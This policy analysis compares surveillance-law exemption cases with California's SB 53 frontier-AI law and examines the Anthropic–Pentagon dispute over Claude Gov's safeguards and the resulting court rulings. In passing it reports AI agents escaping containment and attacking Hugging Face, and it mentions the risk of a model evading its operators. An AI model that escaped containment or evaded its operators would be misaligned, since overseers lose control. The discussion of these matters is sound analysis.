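The campaigners took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch*, the court's Grand Chamber held unanimously that Britain's bulk interception had breached the right to privacy, but by 12 votes to 5 it found no breach in Britain's arrangements for requesting intercepts from foreign agencies (European Court of Human Rights, *UK surveillance regime*, 2021).

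The full judgment, *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, found fundamental deficiencies in bulk interception, including that no independent body had authorised it. The court set a lower standard for intercepts requested from foreign agencies. The law had to set out clearly when an agency could request them and guarantee that it could not use requests to get round domestic law or the convention. Britain's published rules met that standard, and the tribunal and an independent commissioner could review what the agencies did.

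Four of the dissenting judges disagreed only with this part of the ruling. In their *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak* (2021), they argued that material from a foreign agency needed the same protection as material Britain intercepted itself, including independent approval beforehand.

The dissenters had the better argument on the practical risk. Someone whose emails end up at GCHQ suffers the same intrusion whichever agency collected them. Under the majority's rule, a government that wants to avoid independent approval has a reason to ask an ally for the data, and only the ban on circumvention forbids this. Enforcing that ban requires finding out why an agency made a request. The majority could fairly reply that a British body can't approve in advance what the NSA collects for its own purposes, but that reply is weaker when Britain asks for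 the material.

### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

European law also protects personal data that companies send abroad. A company may transfer data freely to a country outside the EU if the European Commission has decided that the country protects personal data adequately. The United States has no general privacy law, so in 2000 it and the EU agreed on Safe Harbor, under which American companies publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles.

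A company could depart from the Safe Harbor principles "to the extent necessary" to meet national security requirements, or where American law imposed a conflicting obligation. This resembles SB 53's strict-conflict clause, except that an agency needs a contract to trigger that clause, while Safe Harbor allowed departures for security demands of any kind. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, had the same exception.

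Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection commissioner in 2013 that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could get it. The commissioner refused to investigate because the European Commission had already approved Safe Harbor. In *Schrems I* (2015) the EU's Court of Justice held that national regulators must examine such complaints, and it struck down the approval.

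European law requires a foreign country's data protection to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The court mainly faulted the Commission for approving Safe Harbor without finding any American rules that limited the government's access to the data, or any effective legal remedy against it. The court also said that general access to the content of people's communications would violate the essence of the right to privacy. It did not decide whether the NSA had seen any of Schrems's data or what the agency had done with it.

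In *Schrems II* (2020) the court examined American law more closely. It held that Section 702 of the surveillance statute did not limit collection to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not enforce their rights against the agencies in an American court. The State Department ombudsperson that Privacy Shield offered instead was not independent enough and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes the fall of both frameworks to American surveillance practices that did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

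The court let companies keep using standard contracts to transfer data, but only if they checked that the other country's law allowed the recipient to honour them. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, a record €1.2 billion for continuing to transfer data under these contracts. The fine resulted from what American law allowed the NSA to do, although American phone companies had escaped any penalty for helping the agency.

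The Court of Justice could strike down these frameworks because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above Commission decisions. The national security exception had to satisfy the Charter, and a regulator or an individual could bring the question to court. California legislators wrote SB 53's exemption into the same statute as its duties, and no higher law guarantees Californians a safety report. A challenger could dispute how a developer had used the exemption but would struggle to have it struck down.

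### The Latombe challenge

The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, began in July 2023. President Biden had issued an executive order in 2022 that limited signals intelligence to what was necessary and proportionate. The order also provided for a Data Protection Review Court, a body within the Justice Department that can require agencies to delete Europeans' data.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's approval of the framework. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, notes that Latombe also sits on the board of France's data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity. He argued that the Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval.

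The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It found that the Review Court had enough safeguards for its independence, including limits on dismissing its judges, and held that bulk collection needed judicial review afterwards but not approval beforehand. It judged the framework by the facts of 2023, so it did not consider the 2025 dismissals from the US privacy oversight board, one of the checks on American agencies that the Commission had relied on.

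Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which has never ruled on the framework. *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) lists the United States as a party, alongside the Commission and Ireland. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

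The Court of Justice had not given judgment by 19 November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). By then the US Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and the European Commission's approval of the framework refers to the FTC's independence. In July the board of EU data protection regulators asked the European Commission to review the framework. Schrems was also preparing a new challenge. A European Commission official said the *Slaughter* ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework.

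The first two frameworks lasted 15 years and four years. The third has survived one court challenge, but a third defeat is at least plausible, because the appeal goes to the court that struck down the first two and American oversight is weaker than when the Commission approved the framework.

### SWIFT's payment records

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks around the world. Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began to subpoena SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. The subpoenas needed no judge's approval, and they reached European payments because SWIFT kept copies of its messages at a data centre in Virginia. Central banks that oversaw SWIFT knew about this but did not tell Europe's privacy regulators.

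The *New York Times* and other American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian data protection law, though it closed the case two years later without a penalty. Meanwhile, SWIFT had decided to keep its European messages in Europe from the end of 2009, out of reach of the subpoenas, so the Treasury then needed Europe's agreement to obtain them.

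The European Parliament rejected a first deal in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. The two sides signed a revised one on 28 June, and it took effect that August. Under it, Europol, the EU's police agency, had to check each American request before SWIFT released any data. EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* notes that the agreement requires the Treasury to tailor its requests as narrowly as possible.

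Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, a panel of data protection regulators, inspected the arrangement in November 2010 and reported in March 2011. According to the European Parliament's *SWIFT implementation report*, the Treasury's four requests were too general and abstract for Europol to tell whether they met the EU's standards. Europol approved all four anyway. EDRi's *SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards* adds that the approvals seemed to rest on unrecorded spoken information. Members of the Parliament accused Europol of rubber-stamping the requests.

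Europol sent comments on the inspection and, in its information note to the Parliament, described a separate EU review as the definitive report on how the agreement was working. But the reviewers also depended on the Treasury. In a later review, the European Commission (2012) acknowledged that the programme's sensitivity limited which documents its team could have.

In its next public statement, quoted on the civil liberties group Statewatch's page *EU-USA*, the supervisory body said that Europol did not see the data or know how much SWIFT transferred. In 2015, according to Statewatch, the body still described a "massive, regular, data transfer" and saw a clear tension between narrow requests and a programme of this kind. As with the NSA's bulk telephone records, analysts looking for unknown links want as much data as possible.

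Secrecy also stopped other officials from checking. In 2012 Europol refused to publish the supervisory body's second inspection report, and a member of the Parliament complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman could not read the report herself because of "technical modalities" that Europol's side had agreed with the Americans. Nobody had submitted those terms to the Parliament or the national governments for approval. When inspectors from the European Data Protection Supervisor returned in 2019, they examined the six latest requests, but EDPS (2019) noted that its role did not include judging whether the agreement was valid.

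In 2013, press reports based on Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately evaded the agreement by also tapping SWIFT directly. The Parliament voted to ask for the agreement's suspension. The Commission questioned the Treasury, received written assurances and announced that November that it had found no breach. Those assurances do not settle the matter, since they came from the government under suspicion.

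### Proof and suspicion

| Case | What a court or official reviewer established | What critics alleged but did not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian warrants | CSIS deliberately kept the allies' role from the court and had no legal authority for the requests | CSIS used allies to watch people whom no judge had approved |
| Canadian metadata | CSE broke the law by failing to disguise identities | CSE did so on purpose |
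| British receipt of US intercepts | The rules were unlawful while they were secret | GCHQ used the NSA to avoid getting British warrants |
| Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield | The Commission approved transfers without adequate protection from US surveillance | The NSA had obtained the complainant's own data |
| SWIFT | Requests were too general for Europol to check | The NSA took payment data outside the 2010 agreement |

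The allegations in the right-hand column vary in strength. The Canadian evidence contradicts the first, because CSE's reviewer checked that CSE had intercepted only what the warrants covered. The others remain open to different degrees, and outsiders had almost no way to test the allegation in the SWIFT case.

Proof of deliberate evasion usually has to come from an agency's internal legal advice. Mosley had that advice because the Canadian government offered its lawyers' opinions as evidence of good faith, and he ruled that they were not privileged. The American appeals court that considered the FBI's telephone records let the government keep its legal opinion secret.

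## Does the privacy record carry over to frontier AI?

Thirteen of the privacy cases have at least a rough start date and a date when the public learned what was wrong. In others, nobody outside government can say when the practice began, such as when GCHQ first received American intercepts or when Canada first sent its allies undisguised metadata. Each lag below runs from the first dated instance of a practice to the first detailed public account. Where the best available start date is the day a state restriction took effect, the lag runs from that day.

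| Case | Exemption or other opening | Unexpected use | Who uncovered it | Years to disclosure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI exigent letters | Emergency exception | Routine requests for phone records | Inspector | 4.0 (March 2003 to March 2007) | FBI ended the letters |
| Warrantless wiretapping | Certified assistance | Interception without court orders | Press | 4.2 (October 2001 to December 2005) | Court orders from 2007; immunity for companies |
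| Bulk telephone records | Presidential orders, then section 215 | Collection of almost everyone's call records | Press, through a leak | 11.7 (October 2001 to June 2013) | Targeted orders from 2015 |
| SWIFT subpoenas | US copies of European data | Searches of European payments | Press | 4.7 (October 2001 to June 2006) | EU-US agreement, 2010 |
| SWIFT approvals | 2010 agreement | Requests too general for Europol to check | Inspector | 0.6 (August 2010 to March 2011) | Further reviews; transfers stayed large |
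| Canadian warrants | General power to investigate | Requests to allies, kept from the court | Inspector | 4.3 (May 2009 to August 2013) | New law let judges authorise surveillance abroad |
| Baltimore phone trackers | FBI secrecy agreement | Hiding the device from judges | Court | About 3 (2011 to 2014) | Warrants required from 2016 |
| California plate readers | Sharing settings; no exemption | Sharing with federal agencies | Auditor | 4.1 (January 2016 to February 2020) | State bulletin and lawsuit |
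| Phone location purchases | Purchase, outside most privacy laws | Use without privacy assessments | Inspector | About 4 (2019 to September 2023) | ICE said it stopped, then reportedly resumed |
| Illinois plate readers | Vendor's pilot; no exemption | Federal searches of state data | Auditor | At most 1.6 (January 2024 to August 2025) | Vendor ended the pilot |
| Washington plate readers | Vendor's settings; no exemption | Border Patrol access | Researchers | At most 0.8 (January to October 2025) | Some cities turned off cameras |
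| Tax addresses | Exception for non-tax crimes | Bulk address matching | Court | About 0.3 (summer to November 2025) | Injunction |
| Medicaid records | 1952 immigration statute | Immigration enforcement | Press | Under 0.1 (June 2025) | Injunction, later narrowed |

The lags are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.6, 3, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.7 and 11.7 years, with a median of 4.0 years.

Few of the start dates are exact. The Black Vault's *Department of Justice Collection Activities Authorized by President George W. Bush*, a copy of a government release, gives one exact date, 4 October 2001, for the first wiretapping authorisation. Others are debatable because FBI staff in New York used exigent letters before the headquarters unit did, Baltimore's police had phone trackers from 2007, and the location purchases could be dated from the end of 2019. Every combination of these alternative dates gives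 a median between 3.7 and 4.1 years.

Journalists uncovered four of the cases, inspectors four, auditors two, courts two and university researchers one. The median was 4.5 years for journalists and 4.0 for inspectors, but four cases each are too few to compare. Crediting one group with a discovery is also somewhat arbitrary, since the Illinois audit followed a news report and journalists learned about the bulk telephone records from Edward Snowden.

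### What the cases have in common

The company or agency involved was not the first to tell the public in any of the thirteen cases. Eight discoveries came from officials or judges with a legal right to see the evidence, and the Washington researchers got their logs through public records law. The nearest exceptions, both outside the table, were disclosures to overseers. Canada's signals agency reported its own metadata error to its reviewer. In 2007 Verizon told members of the House that the FBI had asked it for maps of who its customers called and who those people called in turn, according to the online magazine The Bold Italic.

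Working arrangements often mattered more than statutory wording. No exemption excused the exigent letters, Baltimore's secrecy or the sharing in any of the three plate-reader cases. Fine (2010) attributed the exigent letters partly to FBI staff growing close to the phone company employees in their office, whom they regarded as part of the "team". His office interviewed 29 FBI staff from the unit, and 27 had little or no earlier experience with national security letters. The Illinois Secretary of State said that Flock's leadership had been unaware of the border agency's pilot, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. The tax case does not fit this pattern, because the IRS had a statutory exception and a written agreement and still skipped two of the statute's conditions.

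Disclosure seldom ended a practice. The FBI gave up exigent letters and Flock closed its pilot, but in seven cases the practice could continue in a narrower or newly lawful form:

- the wiretapping,
- the bulk telephone records,
- the SWIFT subpoenas,
- Canada's requests to its allies,
- Baltimore's phone trackers,
- the tax addresses,
- the Medicaid records.

The other four had patchy results. No company in the table is known to have paid a fine. Meta's €1.2 billion penalty in Ireland, which followed from the *Schrems* cases, shows that a regulator can impose a fine when the law is strong enough.

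### Where the comparison is weaker

Privacy laws mostly forbid transfers of personal data. When a phone company hands over records, someone receives them, and there is often a letter or log that an inspector can later read. Frontier AI laws mostly require developers to assess risks and publish documents, so a leak is an omission, such as a transparency report that nobody writes or a confidential filing that leaves out one model.

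This makes an AI leak easier to repair, because a developer can publish a late report, whereas ICE could not be sure it had found every copy of the Medicaid file. It also makes the leak harder to notice. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that reporting duties are valuable because they protect regulators from "unknown unknowns", dangers in a model that regulators have no means of learning about. A partnership that suspends such a duty also removes the regulator's best chance of noticing the suspension. Judging by this alone, AI leaks may take longer than four years to surface.

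Shared weights also make civilian tests useful evidence about secret models. If a developer sells a model to banks and builds a defence version from it, the two share most of their trained weights. A civilian test showing that the model can plan a cyberattack is therefore good evidence that the secret version can. Privacy law has no counterpart, because how a phone company treats one customer's records reveals little about what it did with another's. But the inference is much weaker for safeguards than for capabilities, because an agency can ask the developer to remove refusals and filters. Further training on classified material might also add abilities that the civilian tests never measured. Civilian testing is least informative about a model that has no civilian version.

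Frontier AI also has far fewer organisations to watch. SB 53 covers only a handful of large companies, while dozens of police forces in California alone were sharing plate data with other states. Journalists and researchers examine each major model release. LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before 24 August 2026. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only that July. Nothing in the table was disclosed within weeks by the organisation responsible.

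These announcements are a fairly weak test of secrecy, though, because none of them shows what a developer would do if a defence customer wanted silence. Hugging Face was an outside victim that could have spoken up, and the British institute is a civilian body.

Developers also have more freedom to refuse than phone companies did. CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* notes that Section 702 lets the government compel telecommunications providers to assist it, while the Defense Production Act, which can impose national security requirements on other companies, applies only in a crisis. Anthropic used that freedom when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its models, a demand EFF dates to January 2026. The dispute was public by March. By contrast, when Yahoo refused a surveillance demand in 2008, a secret court ordered it to comply.

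### Where AI may do worse

Under SB 53, private individuals cannot sue over a missing or misleading transparency report. This loss matters because lawsuits in the privacy cases were more useful after a discovery than in making one. Only two discoveries in the table came from court proceedings, but phone customers later obtained a ruling against the bulk records programme, and journalists had to sue for the Medicaid agreement.

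Private suits are also becoming harder under privacy law, as the July 2026 ruling on California's plate-reader law showed. In October 2026, following an earlier ruling that drivers on public streets have no reasonable expectation of privacy, a judge dismissed a challenge to warrantless police searches of San Jose's network of more than 500 plate readers (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). Even so, San Jose had to defend its searches before a judge, while a developer that withholds a report may never have to defend itself in court.

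The government is also a large customer of AI developers. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's agreements with four AI companies let the companies receive briefings on its missions, threats and plans for using AI. In return, the companies promised feedback on its AI strategy and briefings on how their models perform and what is likely to come next. Exchanging briefings is a looser tie than sharing an office and a customer database, as the phone companies did with the FBI. But the employees who attend these briefings will know the most about the partnership and have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

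The government knew that phone companies wanted official cover. According to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies, former Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said it was important for cooperating companies to know that the attorney general had approved the wiretapping. He also thought the approval would have political value if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the programme. SB 53's strict-conflict clause gives developers cover more easily, since it requires a conflicting contract but no official's certification that the work is lawful.

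Late discovery also matters more for AI. A leak that began when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would, at the median lag, become public in January 2030. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Privacy harms also build up before anyone discovers them, but an agency can delete records, whereas it cannot undo an attack that a poorly tested model helped someone carry out.

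SB 53's retention rule fits the privacy record well. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the original for five years, which is longer than twelve of the thirteen lags. The rule doesn't help if the developer never wrote the document.

### Programmes that stayed secret and exemptions that worked

The table lists only practices that someone discovered, and discovery can depend on luck. Under a programme called Hemisphere, which began in 2007, the federal government paid AT&T to let drug agents and local detectives sit beside its employees and search call records dating back to 1987, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DEA phone monitoring more extensive than NSA surveillance* (2013). A citizen activist in Seattle came across the programme, and the *New York Times* reported it in September 2013, an exposure EFF called "pure serendipity". Ten years later the programme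 was still running under a new name and gave police access to more than a trillion call records, according to EPIC's *Sen. Wyden Reveals New Details about the Massive Hemisphere Surveillance Program* (2023).

The Drug Enforcement Administration kept another program secret for longer. Starting in 1992, it and the Justice Department compiled records of nearly all calls from the United States to as many as 116 countries. *USA Today* revealed the program in 2015, according to SlashGear's *What You Need To Know About The U.S. Government's Phone Surveillance Program*.

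These two programmes have lags of about six and 23 years. Adding them to the table leaves the median at 4.0, now the eighth of fifteen values, but doubles the longest lag. The lag for any programme that nobody has found is still growing, so it has no final value. The true typical time to disclosure is therefore probably longer than four years, but nobody can say by how much.

The same problem makes recent disclosures look faster than they are. Four of the five lags under two years belong to practices dated from 2024 or 2025. Vendors' searchable logs and quick lawsuits by state governments may have sped up disclosure. But a practice that began in 2025 can appear in the table only if someone discovered it within two years, and one with a four-year lag will not surface until 2029. The nine older cases have a median lag of 4.1 years.

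Selection bias also makes exemptions look more dangerous than they are, because when agencies respect an exemption's limits, no scandal follows and no court writes an opinion. The FBI's secret 2010 legal opinion described an authority to obtain phone records, and there is no public evidence that the FBI has used it since. So the table shows what leaks look like and how long they last, but not how likely a particular exemption is to leak.

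Estimating that probability requires a sample chosen before the result was known. The privacy record has two rough examples. Justice Department inspectors found 22 unreported possible violations in 77 FBI files, and California's auditor found three of four police forces sharing license plate data widely. Both samples are small, and both concern routine work by many officers, which is a poor comparison for a handful of large AI contracts.

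Researchers who study AI rules face the same difficulty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often do not publish the relevant rules, and an unpublished rule "cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

### How scholars use surveillance law to think about AI

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that official secrecy and the opacity of AI make each other worse. Overseers struggle to see a classified programme, and even its users may not know why a model made a recommendation. Deeks would rely on Congress, courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers, as well as allies, state governments and technology companies.

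The thirteen cases support some of these choices better than others. Inspectors and state auditors made six of the discoveries, and courts made two. Allied governments, companies and Congress made none, though Congress ordered the inspectors' reviews of national security letters and, later, of the wiretapping. Inspectors do not always get the interviews they seek. The five inspectors general who reviewed the wiretapping interviewed about 200 people, but several senior officials, including the vice president's counsel, David Addington, declined or did not reply.

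In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) doubts that technology companies will restrain security agencies, because they have lobbied for military AI and against regulation. The phone companies' record supports this view, but Anthropic's refusal in 2026 counts against treating it as a general rule. Patel is more hopeful about declassification, because the surveillance court opinions already released suggest that the government can publish more than people commonly assume. But Patel doubts that the surveillance court would ask about an AI system's training data and error rates unless Congress told it to.

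Other writers treat permissive statutes as the main problem. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) cites the Patriot Act as giving agencies power to wiretap without warrants. But the warrantless wiretapping that began in October 2001 rested on presidential authorisations, which the president renewed about every 45 days. This matters for AI because a state could remove every exemption for federal agencies from its law and still not stop an agency acting on a president's order.

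Definitions may carry over more directly. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the government does not count its foreign intelligence programmes as "mass domestic surveillance" because they do not target Americans, even though they collect enormous quantities of Americans' communications. A contract that bans mass domestic surveillance by AI could therefore fail to cover these programmes.

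Deeks suggests modelling reports to Congress on those for covert action and the use of military force. Patel objects that such models assume separate events that officials can report one at a time, while an AI system that supports commanders may run continuously. Inspectors could count the FBI's exigent letters, but Congress would have to decide what counts as an event before it could require similar reports on a system that never stops running.

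## Are defence contracts changing developers' own safeguards?

Frontier developers can partly rewrite the rules that bind them, which phone companies could not do with privacy law. SB 53 holds a large developer to a safety framework that the developer writes itself, and a defence customer could press for a weaker one. Government work has clearly loosened one developer's rules on what customers may do with its models, but there is much less evidence on whether it has changed how any developer manages catastrophic risk.

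### Usage policies and safety frameworks

A usage policy sets contract terms for who may do what with a model, whereas a safety framework covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 applies to the usage policy only if the framework relies on it, for example by listing a ban on weapons work among the safeguards that make a capable model safe enough to release. A contract that lifted the ban would then remove a safeguard the company had promised the public.

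The best-documented dispute concerns two terms in Anthropic's usage policy, which forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither is an obvious subject for a safety framework. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of 50 casualties, which surveillance would not meet, and the definition excludes lawful federal activity. Anthropic could probably have dropped both terms without breaking California law, unless its framework had promised to keep them. Refusals and automatic filters are much closer to what a framework covers, and Anthropic had changed some of those for government users before the dispute began.

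### Claude Gov

Much of the public detail about government-only models comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Since March 2025 the department has also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

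| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Tailored to national security users |
| Live monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general rules | Fewer restrictions; by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |

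Monitoring matters most for SB 53 because a developer might cite, in its framework, a filter that can block requests as a safeguard against help with a biological weapon, for example. On Claude Gov, the filter can't block anything. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy there and can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Of the three layers, only the model's training could stop a request.

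Looser settings are reasonable for some of this work. An analyst reading intercepted messages about explosives would constantly trigger a civilian filter, and a vetted user on a closed network is less likely to be a criminal than an anonymous customer. But this reasoning applies only to misuse by customers, not to the risk that someone steals the model or that the model evades its operators.

Safeguards can change for civilian agencies too. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

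Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers test it. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the evaluations. These tests may be thorough, but they check whether the product suits the customer's needs, which makes them a poor substitute for the developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk that SB 53 calls for.

Claude Gov came into use nine months before SB 53 took effect, so the first versions needed no transparency report, but a version deployed since January 2026 might. The strict-conflict clause would be a weak justification for publishing nothing, because Anthropic has described Claude Gov's safeguards in open court. A contract might at most excuse Anthropic from giving some details. It is unclear whether any developer's SB 53 report or system card (another name for a model card) covers a government-only version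 separately, so readers can't assume that a system card's test results apply to the model the military uses.

### How the dispute developed

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

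Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave partly technical reasons. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The company also said that giving up limits it considered essential would contradict its founding purpose.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. By then a second quarrel had started, after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal ruling, press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro,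 on 3 January. Pentagon officials took the question as a sign that Anthropic might cut them off, but Amodei told them the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the department needed it.

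Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

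The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic gave the judges evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

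The Pentagon's better argument was about reliability. In a memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during a military operation. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is right, a commander might have had to wait for a supplier's permission, which no military would accept.

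Anthropic replied that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has it. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, the company cannot shut it down, and the department can test any new model before it replaces the old one. At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that a customer who disliked the terms could choose not to buy the product (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

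On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under the older statute. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had back-door access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael had complained in his memorandum that the company was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin found that officials had punished it for its public criticism. She also pointed out that the government had kept working with Anthropic. In April it was discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software.

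The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the newer statute on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. He wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

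| | California ruling, 27 August | Appeals ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No retaliation: the cause was a refused contract term |
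| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Notice and a hearing afterwards were enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Much of the difference comes from the statutes. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition, and the government had already argued that the two designations were separate actions (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

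The judges also disagreed about motive, which no difference in wording explains. Katsas's account fits the ultimatum, which required Anthropic to sign but not to stay silent. Lin's fits what followed, since the government could have ended the contract without barring every military supplier from doing business with the company. It seems quite possible that the refusal caused the break and that anger at Anthropic's public statements made the punishment harsher.

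In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That slightly overstates the secretary's power, because the secretary must still find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority did not require much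 proof of this, and accepted that a "clean break" could be better than examining each contractor's use of Claude.

Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The court does not appear to have decided yet. The government was also expected to appeal against Lin's ruling (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

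### What the rulings mean for safeguards

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to protect its safeguards. Nobody in the California case disputed that the Pentagon may choose another vendor. Lin's ruling stops officials from punishing a developer for its speech, but they can still require "any lawful use" terms and buy elsewhere if a developer refuses. Both cases concerned federal law, so the judges did not need to consider whether a state safety duty could justify a developer's refusal. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so its power to force a developer to remove a safeguard is also untested.

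The appeals ruling could affect safety frameworks more directly than the contract dispute did. Anthropic had said it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department will always need the next version because it can't use systems "trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

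Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, if a refusal that a developer promised in its framework got in the way of a government user, it could count towards a finding that the developer's product is a supply-chain risk. The court also relied on the contract dispute and on the Pentagon's uncertainty about the operation abroad, and it did not say that any trained refusal is enough. But a developer's lawyer would have to warn the company about the possibility.

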